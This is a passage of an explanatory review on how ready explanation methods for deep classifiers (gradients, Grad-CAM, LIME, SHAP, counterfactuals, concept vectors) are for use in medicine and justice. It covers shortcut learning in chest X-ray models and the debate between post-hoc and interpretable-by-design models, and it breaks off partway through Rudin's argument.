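# How ready deep learning classifiers are to be explained in medicine and justice

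## What it means to explain a deep classifier

A deep classifier is a neural network with many layers that assigns an input to one of several classes, usually with a score for each. The input may be a chest X-ray, a patient's record or the text of a report, and the classes may be diseases, grades of risk or kinds of document. The network learns its rules from labelled examples and stores them as millions of adjustable numbers. People cannot tell from those numbers why an input was assigned to a particular class. Explainable artificial intelligence is the field of research that tries to explain these assignments. Its methods matter most when the output informs a decision about a person, such as whether to treat a patient or release a defendant on bail.

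*Explainable Deep Learning* (Ras, Xie et al., 2020) defines an explanation as any information that helps a user understand, and tell others, why a model produces its outputs. This definition covers nearly everything the field has produced, but it leaves open whether the information is correct, who can use it, and whether it settles anything for the person who receives it. Most of the disagreement is about these questions.

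### One X-ray, from pixels to a flag

In *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026) trained a DenseNet-121, a common network design, on chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). Software had labelled each image for 14 findings, including pneumonia, fluid in the lungs and an enlarged heart, based on radiologists' written reports.

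The computer first shrinks an X-ray to 320 by 320 pixels, which makes 102,400 brightness values. A layer of the network slides small grids of weights across the image. At each position it multiplies the weights by the values beneath them, adds up the products and passes on the sum, usually with negative sums set to zero. The next layer does the same to the output of the one before, and so on through some 120 layers. At the end stands a stack of 1,024 coarse maps of 10 by 10 cells each. The network averages every map to a single number and then, for each finding c, forms a weighted sum:

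z_c = b_c + w_1c·a_1 + w_2c·a_2 + … + w_1024c·a_1024

Here a_k is the average of map k, w_kc is the weight of that map for finding c, and b_c is a constant. The function 1/(1 + e^(−z)) turns each sum into a score between 0 and 1. Training sets the weights. The computer compares the scores for each training image with the labels, works out which way to adjust every weight to reduce the error, and repeats this over many passes through the images.

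To turn scores into decisions, Chapagai and colleagues chose a threshold for each finding that best balanced missed cases against false alarms on a separate set of images. The classifier flagged the finding whenever its score passed the threshold. The choice of threshold has large effects. With thresholds set at NIH, the classifier caught 42% of the X-rays with fluid in the lungs there but under 1% at Stanford Hospital. Yet at Stanford it still gave a random X-ray with the condition a higher score than a random one without it 83% of the time (an area under the curve, or AUROC, of 0.83, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). An explanation of why the Stanford patients got no flag would have to include the threshold, which people chose and which pictures of the network's attention don't show because it lies outside the network.

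### Why the weights are no explanation

Anyone with a classifier's file can inspect every weight. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, counted 6,963,081 parameters in their version of DenseNet-121. Gilpin, Bau and colleagues (2018), in *Explaining Explanations*, reported that ResNet, a larger image network, has about 50 million parameters and uses about ten billion arithmetic operations per image. A person doing one operation a second would need more than 300 years to retrace a single classification, and would only reproduce the score the computer had already given.

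Gilpin and colleagues distinguish a description's completeness from its interpretability. A description is complete to the extent that it lets someone predict what the system will do, so a printout of all parameters and operations is perfectly complete. A description is interpretable to the extent that a person can follow it, so it must be simple and use words that person understands. Nobody could follow the printout, because it is too long and none of the 1,024 maps has a name. Any description short enough to follow leaves things out. Gilpin and colleagues consider it unethical to use such a simplified description to raise trust when its users cannot understand its limits.

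Some researchers study the internals of networks directly. They have found, for example, that some units in image networks respond to curves. They have also found that networks store more features than they have dimensions, which makes the features hard to untangle. According to *Spurious Attention Heads in Vision Transformers* (2026), which reviews this work, medical classifiers are known to pick up irrelevant cues, but the mechanism is still unknown.

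### Explaining afterwards, or building to be read

A post-hoc explanation is an account of a classifier's output that a separate method produces after training. For images it is most often an attribution, which scores each part of the input by its contribution to the output. An attribution drawn over the image as a heatmap is called a saliency map. Grad-CAM derives this map from the network's last feature maps, while methods based on Shapley values use a rule from game theory to divide credit among the parts of the input. In the network above, each cell of the 10 by 10 grid covers 32 by 32 pixels, so a Grad-CAM map is blurry whether or not it is accurate. A counterfactual explanation states what change to the input would have changed the output. For example, it might state that the classifier would not have flagged pneumonia without a particular patch of haze. Ras and colleagues add distillation,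 in which a simple, readable model learns to copy the classifier's outputs.

The alternative to post-hoc explanation is a model that is interpretable by design, also called intrinsic. Its makers build its computation to be readable, so that no separate method is needed to explain it. Some such models score named concepts, such as "irregular border", and classify from those scores; others compare the image with stored prototypes. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) argues that inherent interpretability is a claim that needs the same checks as any post-hoc method. Researchers had regarded attention weights, which set how much each part of an input counts inside some networks, as inherently interpretable, until several studies cast doubt on whether the weights reflected what drove the output.

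Explanations of either kind can be local or global. A local explanation concerns one output, such as why the classifier flagged a particular X-ray. A global explanation concerns what the whole model responds to across patients. Local explanations can add up to a global one. A bright patch in the corner of one heatmap looks like an accident, but the same patch on a hundred X-rays shows that the classifier regularly responds to that corner. Patients nearly always ask about their own result, but the most important faults are often visible only in a global explanation.

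### A hospital's mark on the film

A shortcut is a feature that predicts the label in the training data but has nothing to do with the condition. In the classic example, Zech and colleagues trained pneumonia classifiers on X-rays from NIH, where 1.2% of the images were labelled pneumonia, and from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, where 34.2% were. Because of this difference, a rule that ranked X-rays by hospital alone reached an AUROC of 0.861 on the mixed test set. A classifier trained on both hospitals reached 0.931 on the same test set, but 0.815 on X-rays from Indiana.

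Zech and colleagues also trained a second network to identify the hospital. It classified 22,050 of 22,062 NIH images correctly, and some of its heatmaps were brightest on a metal token that technicians place in the corner of the image to mark left and right. This alone does not show that the pneumonia classifier relied on the hospital to make its predictions. *Adaptation of Foundation Models in Medical Image Analysis* (2026) distinguishes information that can be extracted from a network from information its predictions rely on. Better evidence of reliance comes from an experiment in which Zech and colleagues varied only how the pneumonia cases in the training data were divided between the two hospitals. When the hospitals had equal pneumonia rates, the AUROC was 0.739 on the mixed test set and 0.732 in Indiana. When nearly all the cases came from Mount Sinai, it was 0.899 on the mixed set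 and 0.641 in Indiana.

The problem persists in newer networks. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025) lists surgeons' skin markings among the known shortcuts in dermatology. In *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP* (2026), Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues cite an older classifier for collapsed lung that reached an AUROC of 0.940 on X-rays with a chest drain, which is a treatment for the condition, and 0.770 on those without. In MedCLIP, a newer model trained on images and text, they found a much smaller gap (0.840 against 0.812) and other signs that it relies on drains. Errors in the drain labels make that finding tentative.

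If a pneumonia classifier relies on the metal token, a heatmap that is bright on the token and dark over the lungs has high faithfulness, meaning that it correctly describes what the classifier computed. It therefore exposes the classifier's fault. It has low plausibility, which is agreement with what experts think the right reasons are, because no radiologist diagnoses pneumonia from a piece of metal. A heatmap of the same classifier that lit up a hazy patch of lung would be plausible but unfaithful. According to *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026), a study of breast scans, a heatmap may overlap a lesion because of image structure or preprocessing, whether or not the model used the lesion. Jacovi and Goldberg suspect that a plausible but unfaithful explanation is the worst case. Their example is a judge who sees a prediction of reoffending with an explanation attached and believes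 that the explanation reflects how the model reached its prediction.

Usefulness is another separate property. An explanation is useful if it helps its recipient do a stated task better. *Fool Me Once?* (2024) measures usefulness by how well people classify chest X-rays, while three radiologists separately rate whether each explanation is clinically correct. A useful explanation need not be faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a text classifier with a sham explanation method that highlights random content words when the output is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would do better with it because highlighted punctuation would alert them to wrong outputs, but they would learn nothing about how the classifier works. By contrast, the token heatmap is true and very useful to an engineer, but a doctor with one sick patient learns from it only to disregard the score.

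A plausible heatmap is a poor guide to whether the classifier's output is right, at least for the heatmaps that Chapagai and colleagues tested. They measured how strongly each map concentrated on the chest and found that maps for wrong flags usually scored as well as maps for correct ones. Adding this measure to the classifier's confidence never improved error detection by more than 0.011 in AUROC. They used only this one measure and no human readers, so a radiologist might still get something from the maps that the measure misses.

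### Who asks, and for what

*Beyond Technocratic XAI* (Dhar, Brandl and colleagues, 2025) groups the people who want explanations by how they intend to use them. Developers look for faults, so they need technical explanations that are faithful to the model and mostly global. Doctors have to decide, often quickly, whether to act on an output. Auditors and compliance officers check whether a system is fair, robust and compliant with rules, and a regulator who must approve a classifier has much the same needs. Patients want to understand or contest a decision, and usually lack the medical or technical training that the others have.

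*Interpretable to Whom?* (Tomsett, Braines and colleagues, 2018) describes the roles people have in relation to a system that predicts whether a defendant would be dangerous if released on bail. The judge consults the system and decides. The defendant may want to challenge the decision, for instance as discriminatory, and on appeal the defence lawyers become examiners of the system. The roles are less clear in medicine. Tomsett and colleagues debated among themselves whether the doctor or the patient counts as the decision-maker, since the doctor is accountable for the treatment but the patient has the final say.

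For a long time, explanation methods were used mainly by developers. *Beyond Expertise and Roles* (2021) notes that many organisations said they wanted to give users insight into their systems, but in practice only developers used the tools. Giving everyone else the same output would not have fixed this. *GFGE* (2026), a framework that covers both post-hoc and intrinsic methods, argues that neither a transparent model nor a plausible post-hoc explanation automatically meets the recipient's need.

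### Models that write their own reasons

Many classification tasks no longer need a purpose-built network. Vision-language models, which take in images and text and produce text, can classify a scan on request. In *The Value of System 1 Models in Medicine* (2026), GPT-6 Luna Decisions scored 0.95 out of 1 at recognising pneumonia in children and 0.73 on chest X-ray findings. *Zero-shot evaluation of open vision-language models as System 1 decision models* (2026) reports that Gemma 4, an open general-purpose model, had an AUROC of 0.942 on the written reports of CT scans and 0.732 on the scans themselves. Specialised training still helps. *A frontier machine intelligence for human neuroimaging* (Hollon, 2026) describes Neuro-VL, a model trained on nearly a million brain-imaging studies that outperformed frontier general-purpose models at diagnosis and can discuss its findings.

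These models give reasons in words when asked, but the written reason is another output of the same network, and nothing guarantees that it describes the computation behind the answer. *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (2024) argues that language models' explanations of themselves are plausible by default because of how developers train the models. Expert review does not provide that guarantee either. The radiologists in *CheXthought* (2026) scored models' step-by-step reasoning about chest X-rays for factual accuracy, causal support and location, which are all measures of the text's medical quality.

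Nam, Fensore and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Cross-Signal Coherence in Mammography Vision-Language Models*, asked four models for a category, a confidence and a one-sentence reason on each mammogram. In one case a model described a normal breast but chose the category for an incomplete assessment that needs more imaging. That category was the correct label, so scoring on accuracy alone counts the contradictory response as a success. Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image*, kept the question but swapped the image. One medical model answered yes whatever X-ray it received. Four systems did use the image, but when the new X-ray called for the opposite answer, they still repeated about half of the answers they had first got right. On 200 cases two radiologists scored 86% and 82%, and the systems scored between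 50% and 73%. Both studies used open models, and Nam and colleagues used small ones, so the scores don't measure the best systems of 2026. The studies do show that a model can give a fluent reason with an answer that depends little on the image.

### Ready for what?

Whether an explanation is ready thus depends on its stated use and recipient, and it must pass three tests. First, it must be faithful enough to the model. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that every explanation loses information and will be wrong for some inputs, so demanding perfect faithfulness would rule out all of them. Second, it must be useful to its recipient, which has to be shown with evidence from people doing the task. Third, it must satisfy the duty owed, which differs between a company that has to show a regulator that its product is safe, a doctor who needs a patient's consent, and a court that must give a defendant reasons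 he can answer. The token heatmap is accurate and helps a developer look for faults, but it does not justify the treatment to a patient who asks why the hospital treated her for pneumonia.

People take four positions on how to weigh these tests in high-stakes decisions. Defenders of post-hoc explanation would keep an accurate classifier as it is if a separate method explains its outputs well enough. Advocates of interpretable design, including the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, want models whose own computation people can read, so that the explanation doesn't have to approximate the model. Others would rather rely on evidence of performance from trials and from monitoring in use, and fear that explanations of single outputs give false reassurance. A fourth group argues that the person judged is owed reasons, however accurate the classifier is, because she cannot contest the decision without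 them.

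## The case for explaining a trained classifier afterwards

For many medical tasks, the most accurate classifiers are existing deep networks whose makers did not design them for people to understand. Defenders of post-hoc explanation would keep these networks and add a separate method that partly explains how they work. They accept that the explanations are imperfect but argue that they are good enough to expose faults, help hospitals monitor a classifier in use and help clinicians decide how much to trust an output.

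### Keeping a classifier that works

Replacing a classifier that performs well with an interpretable one may be costly, as Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017) point out in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, give an example in which changing a network made it less accurate. An older heatmap method worked only on networks with a particular final stage, so researchers had to rebuild and retrain other networks before using it. For VGG-16, a common image network, this raised the error rate on everyday photographs from 30.4% to 33.4%. Grad-CAM draws its heatmaps without changing the network, so the error rate stayed at 30.4%. This example covers one network and one redesign, so it is weak evidence about how accurate the best interpretable designs are today.

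Patrício, Neves and Teixeira (2022), in *Explainable Deep Learning Methods in Medical Image Classification*, attribute the early spread of post-hoc methods in medicine to the same convenience, that they fit any network without customisation. They add that many researchers have since turned to interpretable designs because of doubts about what post-hoc explanations mean. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, argue that methods that treat the classifier as a closed box can also explain future classifiers and help a buyer compare very different candidates.

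Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, make a more principled argument. A simple model is its own best explanation, but nobody could follow a complex one, so people need a simpler "explanation model" that approximates it. On this view, a post-hoc explanation is meant to leave things out, and its quality depends on whether it keeps what the recipient needs.

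Defenders of explaining a classifier after training want the explanations to serve several groups. Samek, Wiegand and Müller (2017), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, want experts to be able to verify a system, engineers to improve it, scientists to learn from the patterns it finds, and companies to comply with the law. Jin, Sergeeva and colleagues (2021), in *Explainable Deep Learning in Healthcare*, emphasize clinicians, who should be able to examine how a model reached a recommendation before deciding whether to reject it. How well the methods can serve these groups depends on what the methods compute.

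### Gradients

One of the earliest methods for deep image classifiers reuses the machinery of training. During training, the computer works out how a small change to each weight would change the error. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, kept the weights fixed and worked out how a small change to each pixel would change the score for a class. If the classifier were linear, with the score S(x) = w_1·x_1 + … + w_n·x_n + b, the size of w_i would show directly how much pixel i matters. A deep network is far from linear, but very close to any one image it behaves almost like a linear function, with these weights:

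w_i = ∂S/∂x_i, taken at that image

The weight w_i is the slope of the score as pixel i gets brighter. The saliency map shows the size of each slope but not its sign. For a grey-scale image such as an X-ray, the map has one value per pixel, and a single backward pass through the network computes them all.

A slope measures how sensitive the score is to a pixel, which differs from how much the pixel contributed to the score. Samek and colleagues describe a photograph of a rooster partly hidden by yellow flowers. The slopes are large at the flowers, even though flowers are no evidence of a rooster, because changing those pixels to reveal more of the bird would raise the score for "rooster". Samek and colleagues prefer layer-wise relevance propagation, which distributes the score backwards through the layers, giving each unit a share in proportion to what it passed forward.

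Slopes can also be zero where the evidence is strongest. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the example of a network with one input, x, whose output rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1, and then stays at 1. At x = 2 the slope is zero, so the gradient method assigns x no importance, although x alone raised the output. The method may likewise assign no importance to haze in a lung when a pneumonia classifier's score would not change with slightly more or less of it.

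Their remedy, Integrated Gradients, collects slopes along a route. The user chooses a baseline x′ that stands for the absence of any signal, usually a black image. The computer changes the baseline into the real image x in small equal steps and measures the slopes at every step. It then averages the slopes for each pixel and multiplies the average by the pixel's total change:

IG_i = (x_i − x′_i) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂x_i dα

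Here F is the network's score and α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the image. In the one-input example, with a baseline of 0, the slope is 1 along the first half of the route and 0 along the second. Multiplying the average slope of 0.5 by the total change in x of 2 gives x a credit of 1, which is the whole rise in the output. The credits always add up to the difference between the score for the image and the score for the baseline. Sundararajan and colleagues needed 20 to 300 steps to come within 5% of the exact value.

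They applied the method to a network that grades diabetic retinopathy, the damage that diabetes does to the retina. On the image they show, the credit is concentrated on a few spots that look like lesions. It is positive around the edges of the spots and negative inside them, which suggests the network responds to a lesion's boundary. They thought specialists might use such maps to settle borderline grades, but a single image cannot test whether the maps would help.

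The choice of baseline affects the map too. Because the formula multiplies by x_i − x′_i, a pixel that is black in the image gets no credit against a black baseline, however much the network relies on it. Air looks dark on a chest X-ray, so a black baseline would tend to understate the evidence for a collapsed lung, whose sign is a dark space beside the lung.

### Grad-CAM

Pixel-by-pixel maps are detailed, but the maps for two different classes in the same picture can look nearly identical. Grad-CAM gives up detail to separate the classes better. It works on the last feature maps of the network, which still record where things are in the image but respond to larger patterns than single pixels. The computer first finds the slope of the class score y_c with respect to every cell of every map. It averages these slopes over each map k to get one weight for that map:

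α_k = (1/Z) Σ_ij ∂y_c/∂A_k,ij

A_k,ij is the value of map k in row i and column j, and Z is the number of cells. The computer then adds the maps together with these weights and sets every negative result to zero:

L_ij = max(0, Σ_k α_k·A_k,ij)

Finally, software stretches this small grid over the original image as a heatmap.

In the chest X-ray network that Chapagai and colleagues trained, the sum z_c is the constant b_c plus the average of each 10 by 10 map times that map's weight w_kc. Each cell counts for a hundredth of its map's average, so its slope is w_kc/100, and α_k is w_kc/100 as well. Adding up all 100 cells of the weighted map, before any negatives are set to zero, therefore gives exactly z_c − b_c. For this kind of network, Grad-CAM divides the final sum among the regions of the image without approximation.

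The heatmap that reaches the doctor is less exact. Setting negative values to zero hides every region that counted against the finding. Each cell's value is also computed through some 120 layers and can depend on pixels far outside the coloured square. A bright cell over the left lung means that the network produced a high value at that position, but not necessarily that the left lung caused it.

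Selvaraju and colleagues used the method to find and repair a shortcut, although their example comes from ordinary photographs. They trained VGG-16 to tell doctors from nurses, with 250 pictures of each from an image search engine. The network did well on more pictures from the same search but reached only 82% in a later test. They could not have located the problem from that score alone, but the heatmaps were bright on faces and hairstyles, so they checked the training pictures and found that 78% of the doctors were men and 93% of the nurses were women. They added pictures of female doctors and male nurses, kept the two classes equal in size and retrained the network, which reached 90% on a more balanced test.

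### LIME

Gradient methods need access to the inside of the network. LIME, which Ribeiro and colleagues introduced, only needs to run the classifier and read its scores. A hospital could therefore use it on a commercial product whose maker keeps the weights secret. For an image it works as follows:

1. Software divides the image into patches of similar neighbouring pixels.
2. It makes many copies of the image, greys out a random selection of patches in each, and records the classifier's score f(z) for every copy z.
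3. It gives each copy a weight according to its closeness to the original x, with π(z) = exp(−D(x, z)²/σ²). D is the distance between the two, and σ sets how fast the weight falls with distance.
4. It fits a linear model g that predicts the scores from a list z′ of ones and zeros, which records the patches that each copy kept. The fit minimises Σ π(z)·(f(z) − g(z′))² and may use only a few patches, for example ten.

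The coefficients of g are the explanation. A patch with a large positive coefficient raised the score for images close to this one. The same method works for text, with words in place of patches, and for patients' records. In an example from Ribeiro and colleagues, a model predicts flu, and LIME lists sneezing and headache as evidence for flu and the absence of fatigue as evidence against.

The simple linear model can describe a complex classifier because the two only have to match close to one case. However, it can only explain an image's label in terms of patches of the image. Ribeiro and colleagues mention a model that labels sepia-toned photographs as "retro". No patch explains that label, because the tone covers the whole photograph. If one hospital's X-ray machine made all its images slightly darker and a classifier used this as a shortcut, the shortcut would be equally hard to see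 in patches.

In LIME's best-known test, the researchers planted a fault in a classifier. They trained it on 20 photographs in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did, so it learned to detect snow. They then showed ten of its outputs, two of them wrong, to 27 graduate students who had taken a course in machine learning. At first, 10 students trusted the classifier and 12 mentioned snow as a possible cue. After they saw LIME's explanations of the same ten images, 3 trusted it and 25 mentioned snow. No comparison group looked at the images again without explanations, so a second look may account for part of the change, but the change was large enough that the explanations very likely helped. However, snow is easy to recognise, and many of the shortcuts that medical classifiers learn are less obvious.

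A larger experiment compared explanations with the usual accuracy score. Ribeiro and colleagues trained two support vector machines, a type of classifier older than deep networks, to tell online posts about Christianity from posts about atheism. The first relied on accidental words such as "Posting", which appeared in the message headers. It scored 94.0% on held-out posts, while the second, trained with many such words removed, scored 88.6%. On web pages from elsewhere, the first scored 57.3% and the second 69.0%. Crowd workers without expertise in machine learning saw a few documents with the important words highlighted, and they usually picked the second classifier, even though the first had the higher held-out accuracy. A test on outside data would also have revealed the problem, so the explanations were most useful to people who had no such data.

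### Shapley values and SHAP

LIME's results depend on settings that its designers chose by rule of thumb, such as the formula for closeness. Shapley values replace these choices with a rule from game theory for dividing the proceeds of joint work. The rule credits each part of the input with the average change in the score from adding that part, across every order in which the parts could be added.

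Suppose that a pneumonia classifier responds to two regions of an X-ray, a lung opacity A (a hazy patch that may be a sign of pneumonia) and a hospital mark B. It gives a score of 0.10 with neither region present, 0.40 with only the opacity, 0.50 with only the mark and 0.90 with both. There are two possible orders:

| Order of joining | Credit to opacity A | Credit to mark B |
|---|---|---|
| A, then B | 0.40 − 0.10 = 0.30 | 0.90 − 0.40 = 0.50 |
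| B, then A | 0.90 − 0.50 = 0.40 | 0.50 − 0.10 = 0.40 |
| Average | 0.35 | 0.45 |

The two credits sum to 0.80, the full rise from 0.10 to 0.90. The mark receives more credit than the disease, so the method has revealed a shortcut. A doctor who saw only the 0.90 score would have taken it as strong evidence of pneumonia, but the same lung would have scored 0.40 without the mark.

With more than two regions, the general formula for the credit of region i is:

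φ_i = Σ_S [ |S|!·(|F| − |S| − 1)! / |F|! ] × [ f(S with i) − f(S) ]

F is the set of all regions, and the sum runs over every set S of regions that leaves out i. The function f(S) is the score when only the regions in S are present, and |S| is the number of regions in S. The fraction in front is the share of orders in which exactly the members of S come before i. With two regions, this fraction is always one half, as in the table.

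Lundberg and Lee gave this approach its standard form in machine learning, SHAP. They considered all explanations that assign a number to each part of the input and add the numbers up, a family that includes LIME. They showed that within this family, only Shapley values meet three conditions. The numbers must add up to the model's output. An absent part must get zero. If the model changes so that a part adds at least as much as before in every combination, that part's number must not fall.

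If the software cuts an X-ray into 100 regions, the formula for Shapley values runs over about 10³⁰ combinations, so the software has to estimate the values from a sample. Kernel SHAP does this with LIME's regression but weights each copy of the X-ray differently, by (M − 1)/(C(M, s)·s·(M − s)), where M is the number of regions, s is the number the copy keeps, and C(M, s) is the number of ways to choose s regions out of M. Copies that keep almost all or almost none of the regions get the most weight because they show the effect of a single region most clearly.

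Leaving out a region of an image is also a problem, because a network that takes a whole X-ray as input can't simply be run without the opacity. Something has to fill the gap. Lundberg and Lee average the score over the values that the missing part could have had, usually treating that part as independent of the rest of the image. Sundararajan and colleagues suspect that the resulting mixtures may look unlike anything in the network's training data and distort the credits.

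Even without such distortions, two well-founded methods can disagree. Sundararajan and colleagues consider a function that returns the smaller of two inputs, whose values are 1 and 3 and whose baselines are both 0. Integrated Gradients gives all the credit to the first input because it limits the output. The Shapley rule gives each input half because neither raises the output without the other. Sundararajan and colleagues call the choice between these results "somewhat subjective". A diagnosis that requires two signs has the same structure, so a doctor could receive two different explanations of the same score, each correct by its own rule.

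### Counterfactuals as a search

Attributions divide up a score. A counterfactual explanation instead describes a nearby input that would have received a different one. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (2017), which proposed such explanations for people subject to automated decisions, turns the search for one into a problem much like training. In training, the computer keeps the examples fixed and adjusts the weights. Here it keeps the weights fixed and adjusts the input x′ to minimise:

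λ·(f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

The first term is small when the score f(x′) is close to the desired score y′. The second is small when x′ is close to the original input x. The computer repeats the search with larger and larger λ until the score is close enough to the target. For records with named entries, the paper suggests this distance:

d(x, x′) = Σ_k |x_k − x′_k| / MAD_k

MAD_k is the median absolute deviation, which measures how much entry k typically varies between people. Dividing by it gives less weight to changes in entries that vary a lot. Adding up absolute differences favours counterfactuals that change only a few entries, which are easier to put into words. Searches from different random starting points can end at different counterfactuals, so one person may get several.

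Suppose that the classifier in the earlier example, with the opacity and the hospital mark, flags pneumonia at any score above 0.45. Removing the mark lowers the score from 0.90 to 0.40 and the flag disappears, whereas removing the opacity lowers it only to 0.50 and the flag stays. A doctor who knows nothing about networks can understand the explanation "Without the hospital mark, the classifier would not have flagged this X-ray", which reveals the shortcut. This explanation also takes the threshold into account, which attributions of the score leave out.

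A counterfactual can reveal that a decision depends on a factor, but it can't rule out other factors. According to *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, a counterfactual that changes a person's race is evidence that race affected the decision, but one that doesn't change race fails to show that race was irrelevant.

Counterfactuals are harder to use with images. The smallest change that flips an image classifier's output is often a faint pattern spread over thousands of pixels, which people can barely see. Researchers call these patterns adversarial perturbations and find them with the same search that produces counterfactuals. The altered image is close to the original, but no camera would produce it. The paper therefore concluded that counterfactuals could not yet serve as reliable explanations for natural images. To say what would happen if an opacity were removed,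 researchers need a method that can generate a realistic image of the lung without it, which the search does not provide.

### Testing for a named concept

All the methods so far explain a classifier's output in terms of pixels, patches or entries in a record. Engineers often want to know whether a classifier uses a named concept, such as hospital marks in general. They can test this on a trained network with the concept activation vectors of Kim and colleagues.

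The engineer collects examples of the concept, such as X-rays that show the metal token, and a set of random X-rays. Kim and colleagues got results with as few as 30 pictures of a concept. The computer runs both sets through the network and records the values at one layer. It then trains a simple linear classifier to separate the two sets of values. The concept activation vector v is at right angles to the boundary between them and points from the random examples towards the concept examples.

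The next step measures whether the network's output responds to that direction. For an X-ray x with layer values f(x), the computer finds how fast the class score h changes when it pushes those values slightly along v:

S(x) = ∇h(f(x)) · v

The final score is the fraction of X-rays in a class for which S(x) is positive. If the concept had no consistent effect, the fraction would be about 0.5. Even a meaningless set of pictures produces some vector, so Kim and colleagues repeat the procedure, typically 500 times with new random examples, and keep a concept only if its scores differ reliably from 0.5.

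The linear classifier only shows that someone can extract the concept from the network, while the slope along v is evidence about whether the predictions rely on it. The final score also covers a whole class of images, whereas someone using heatmaps has to look at many of them and judge whether they have something in common. Kim and colleagues also tried the method on a diabetic retinopathy classifier and reported that it gave insight where the classifier disagreed with a specialist's knowledge.

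Somebody has to suspect a concept before they can test for it with a vector, so a heatmap is more useful to someone who has no suspicion yet. The vector also depends on the example pictures. If every X-ray with a token comes from the same hospital, the vector may stand for anything that the hospital's images share.

### Shortcuts in medical classifiers

The hospital shortcut that Zech and colleagues described in 2018 is a documented medical case in which a post-hoc method helped, because heatmaps drew attention to the metal token. Nobody had labelled the tokens, and no accuracy score would have revealed them. The heatmaps provided a lead with little effort, and a separate experiment with the hospitals' pneumonia rates tested it.

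Newer cases also need more than one kind of evidence. Pedersen and colleagues, for example, combined several signs of MedCLIP's apparent reliance on chest drains. Heatmaps are weaker still on single images, and those that Chapagai and colleagues tested did little to separate wrong flags from correct ones. The evidence so far supports developers using post-hoc methods to find faults that recur across many patients, but gives much less support to using them to warn of errors in individual cases.

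Explaining a trained classifier can reveal faults that don't show up in its accuracy scores. Ribeiro and colleagues describe a dataset in which the patient's ID number was strongly correlated with the diagnosis. The correlation was present in both the training and validation data, so a model that used the ID scored very well on both. This fault would have been very hard to notice from the model's outputs, but immediately obvious from an explanation that listed "patient ID" as a reason.

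Samek and colleagues describe a more dangerous example. A model that predicted the risk of dying from pneumonia learned that patients with asthma and heart problems had a much lower risk than healthy people. The pattern was real, but it arose because hospitals had watched these vulnerable patients closely and the extra care had kept them alive. A hospital that used the model to decide who needed care would have taken that care away from them. More data from the same hospitals would have confirmed the pattern, but any doctor who saw the rule would have objected. Samek and colleagues do not report that a post-hoc method discovered the fault, and it would also have been visible in a model interpretable by design, so the case shows the value of seeing how a model reaches its predictions, whatever the method.

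### Trials, monitoring and the single patient

Cinà, Röber and colleagues (2025) give the fullest defence of explanation in medicine in *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare*. They answer seven criticisms and defend the whole field, including interpretable designs. One criticism is that medicine should rely on randomised trials, as it does with drugs whose mechanism nobody knows. Cinà and colleagues agree that no explanation can replace a trial. But trials are slow and expensive, their participants often differ from the patients doctors treat, and most new medications fail in them. Starting many trials of tools whose workings are entirely unknown would be wasteful and possibly harmful. Developers can use explanations to discard clinically implausible models first.

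They also reject the comparison with drugs. Medicine already requires different levels of understanding for different tools. Only specialists may operate an X-ray machine, for example, because an informed operator can control the kinds of failure it has. Classifiers can be biased against groups of patients, become less reliable when the incoming data change, and rely on accidental correlations. A hospital can also start using one on a great many patients very quickly. They argue that these risks justify more oversight than other treatments get.

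Part of that oversight would come from the clinicians who use the classifier every day. If the reasons for an output look odd, a doctor can report them, and a series of such reports may reveal a fault that no one foresaw. An explanation can also help with the current patient by giving the doctor more information to weigh. Doctors routinely weigh conflicting results, such as a CT scan that suggests an infection and blood tests that do not. If the explanation shows that the classifier treated certain laboratory results as harmless, and the doctor finds those results worrying, she has a specific reason to distrust the output for this patient.

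Explaining a trained classifier afterwards works best when each part of the input means something by itself. Cinà and colleagues concede that pixels do not. When a heatmap highlights a kidney, nobody knows whether the network responded to what a doctor recognises as a kidney or to something else in the same place. With patients' records, by contrast, they say that an explanation that singles out body mass index and blood glucose gives a clinician something to check. The concession is large because so many medical deep classifiers work on images. The argument about single patients is therefore strongest for records, while the argument about finding faults during development applies to both records and images.

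Their replies to other criticisms are less conclusive. They answer the objection that noise or deliberate attacks can make explanations wrong by saying that every technology has failures and that people can learn to counter them. They answer the objection that users misread explanations by arguing that many researchers misuse p-values too, and that this is no good reason to give up significance tests. They recommend better training. But users can only correct for failures they can detect, and a wrong explanation often looks like a right one. Experiments are needed to show whether trained clinicians decide better with explanations.

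The defence has also become more modest. Cinà, Röber and colleagues (2022), in *Why we do need Explainable AI for Healthcare*, an earlier version of the same article, called explainable AI "our main tool against loss of control". The 2025 version called it "a useful tool". The earlier version also said that explanation methods lead developers to discard the vast majority of models before testing, while the later one says only that this may happen. Neither version supports a legal requirement to use a particular method. The 2025 article suggests that guidelines should permit explanation methods and require an argument for the one chosen, since the field may not be mature enough for hard requirements.

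The later version also adds advice to use a simple, readable model whenever possible. Post-hoc explanation is then the right choice only where no readable model performs well enough. Its defenders believe this is true of much of medicine, especially medical imaging.

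## The case for classifiers that are interpretable by design

The best-known argument for building classifiers that people can read is Rudin's (2018) *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*. She argues against "black boxes", which she defines as models that are too complicated for anyone to understand or that their owners keep secret.

### Rudin's argument

Her reasoning runs as follows:

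1. A post-hoc explanation is a second, simpler model that approximates the classifier.
2. If it matched the classifier on every input, it could replace the classifier, and nobody would need the original.
3. Any simpler explanation must therefore be wrong for some inputs, and its recipient does not know which.
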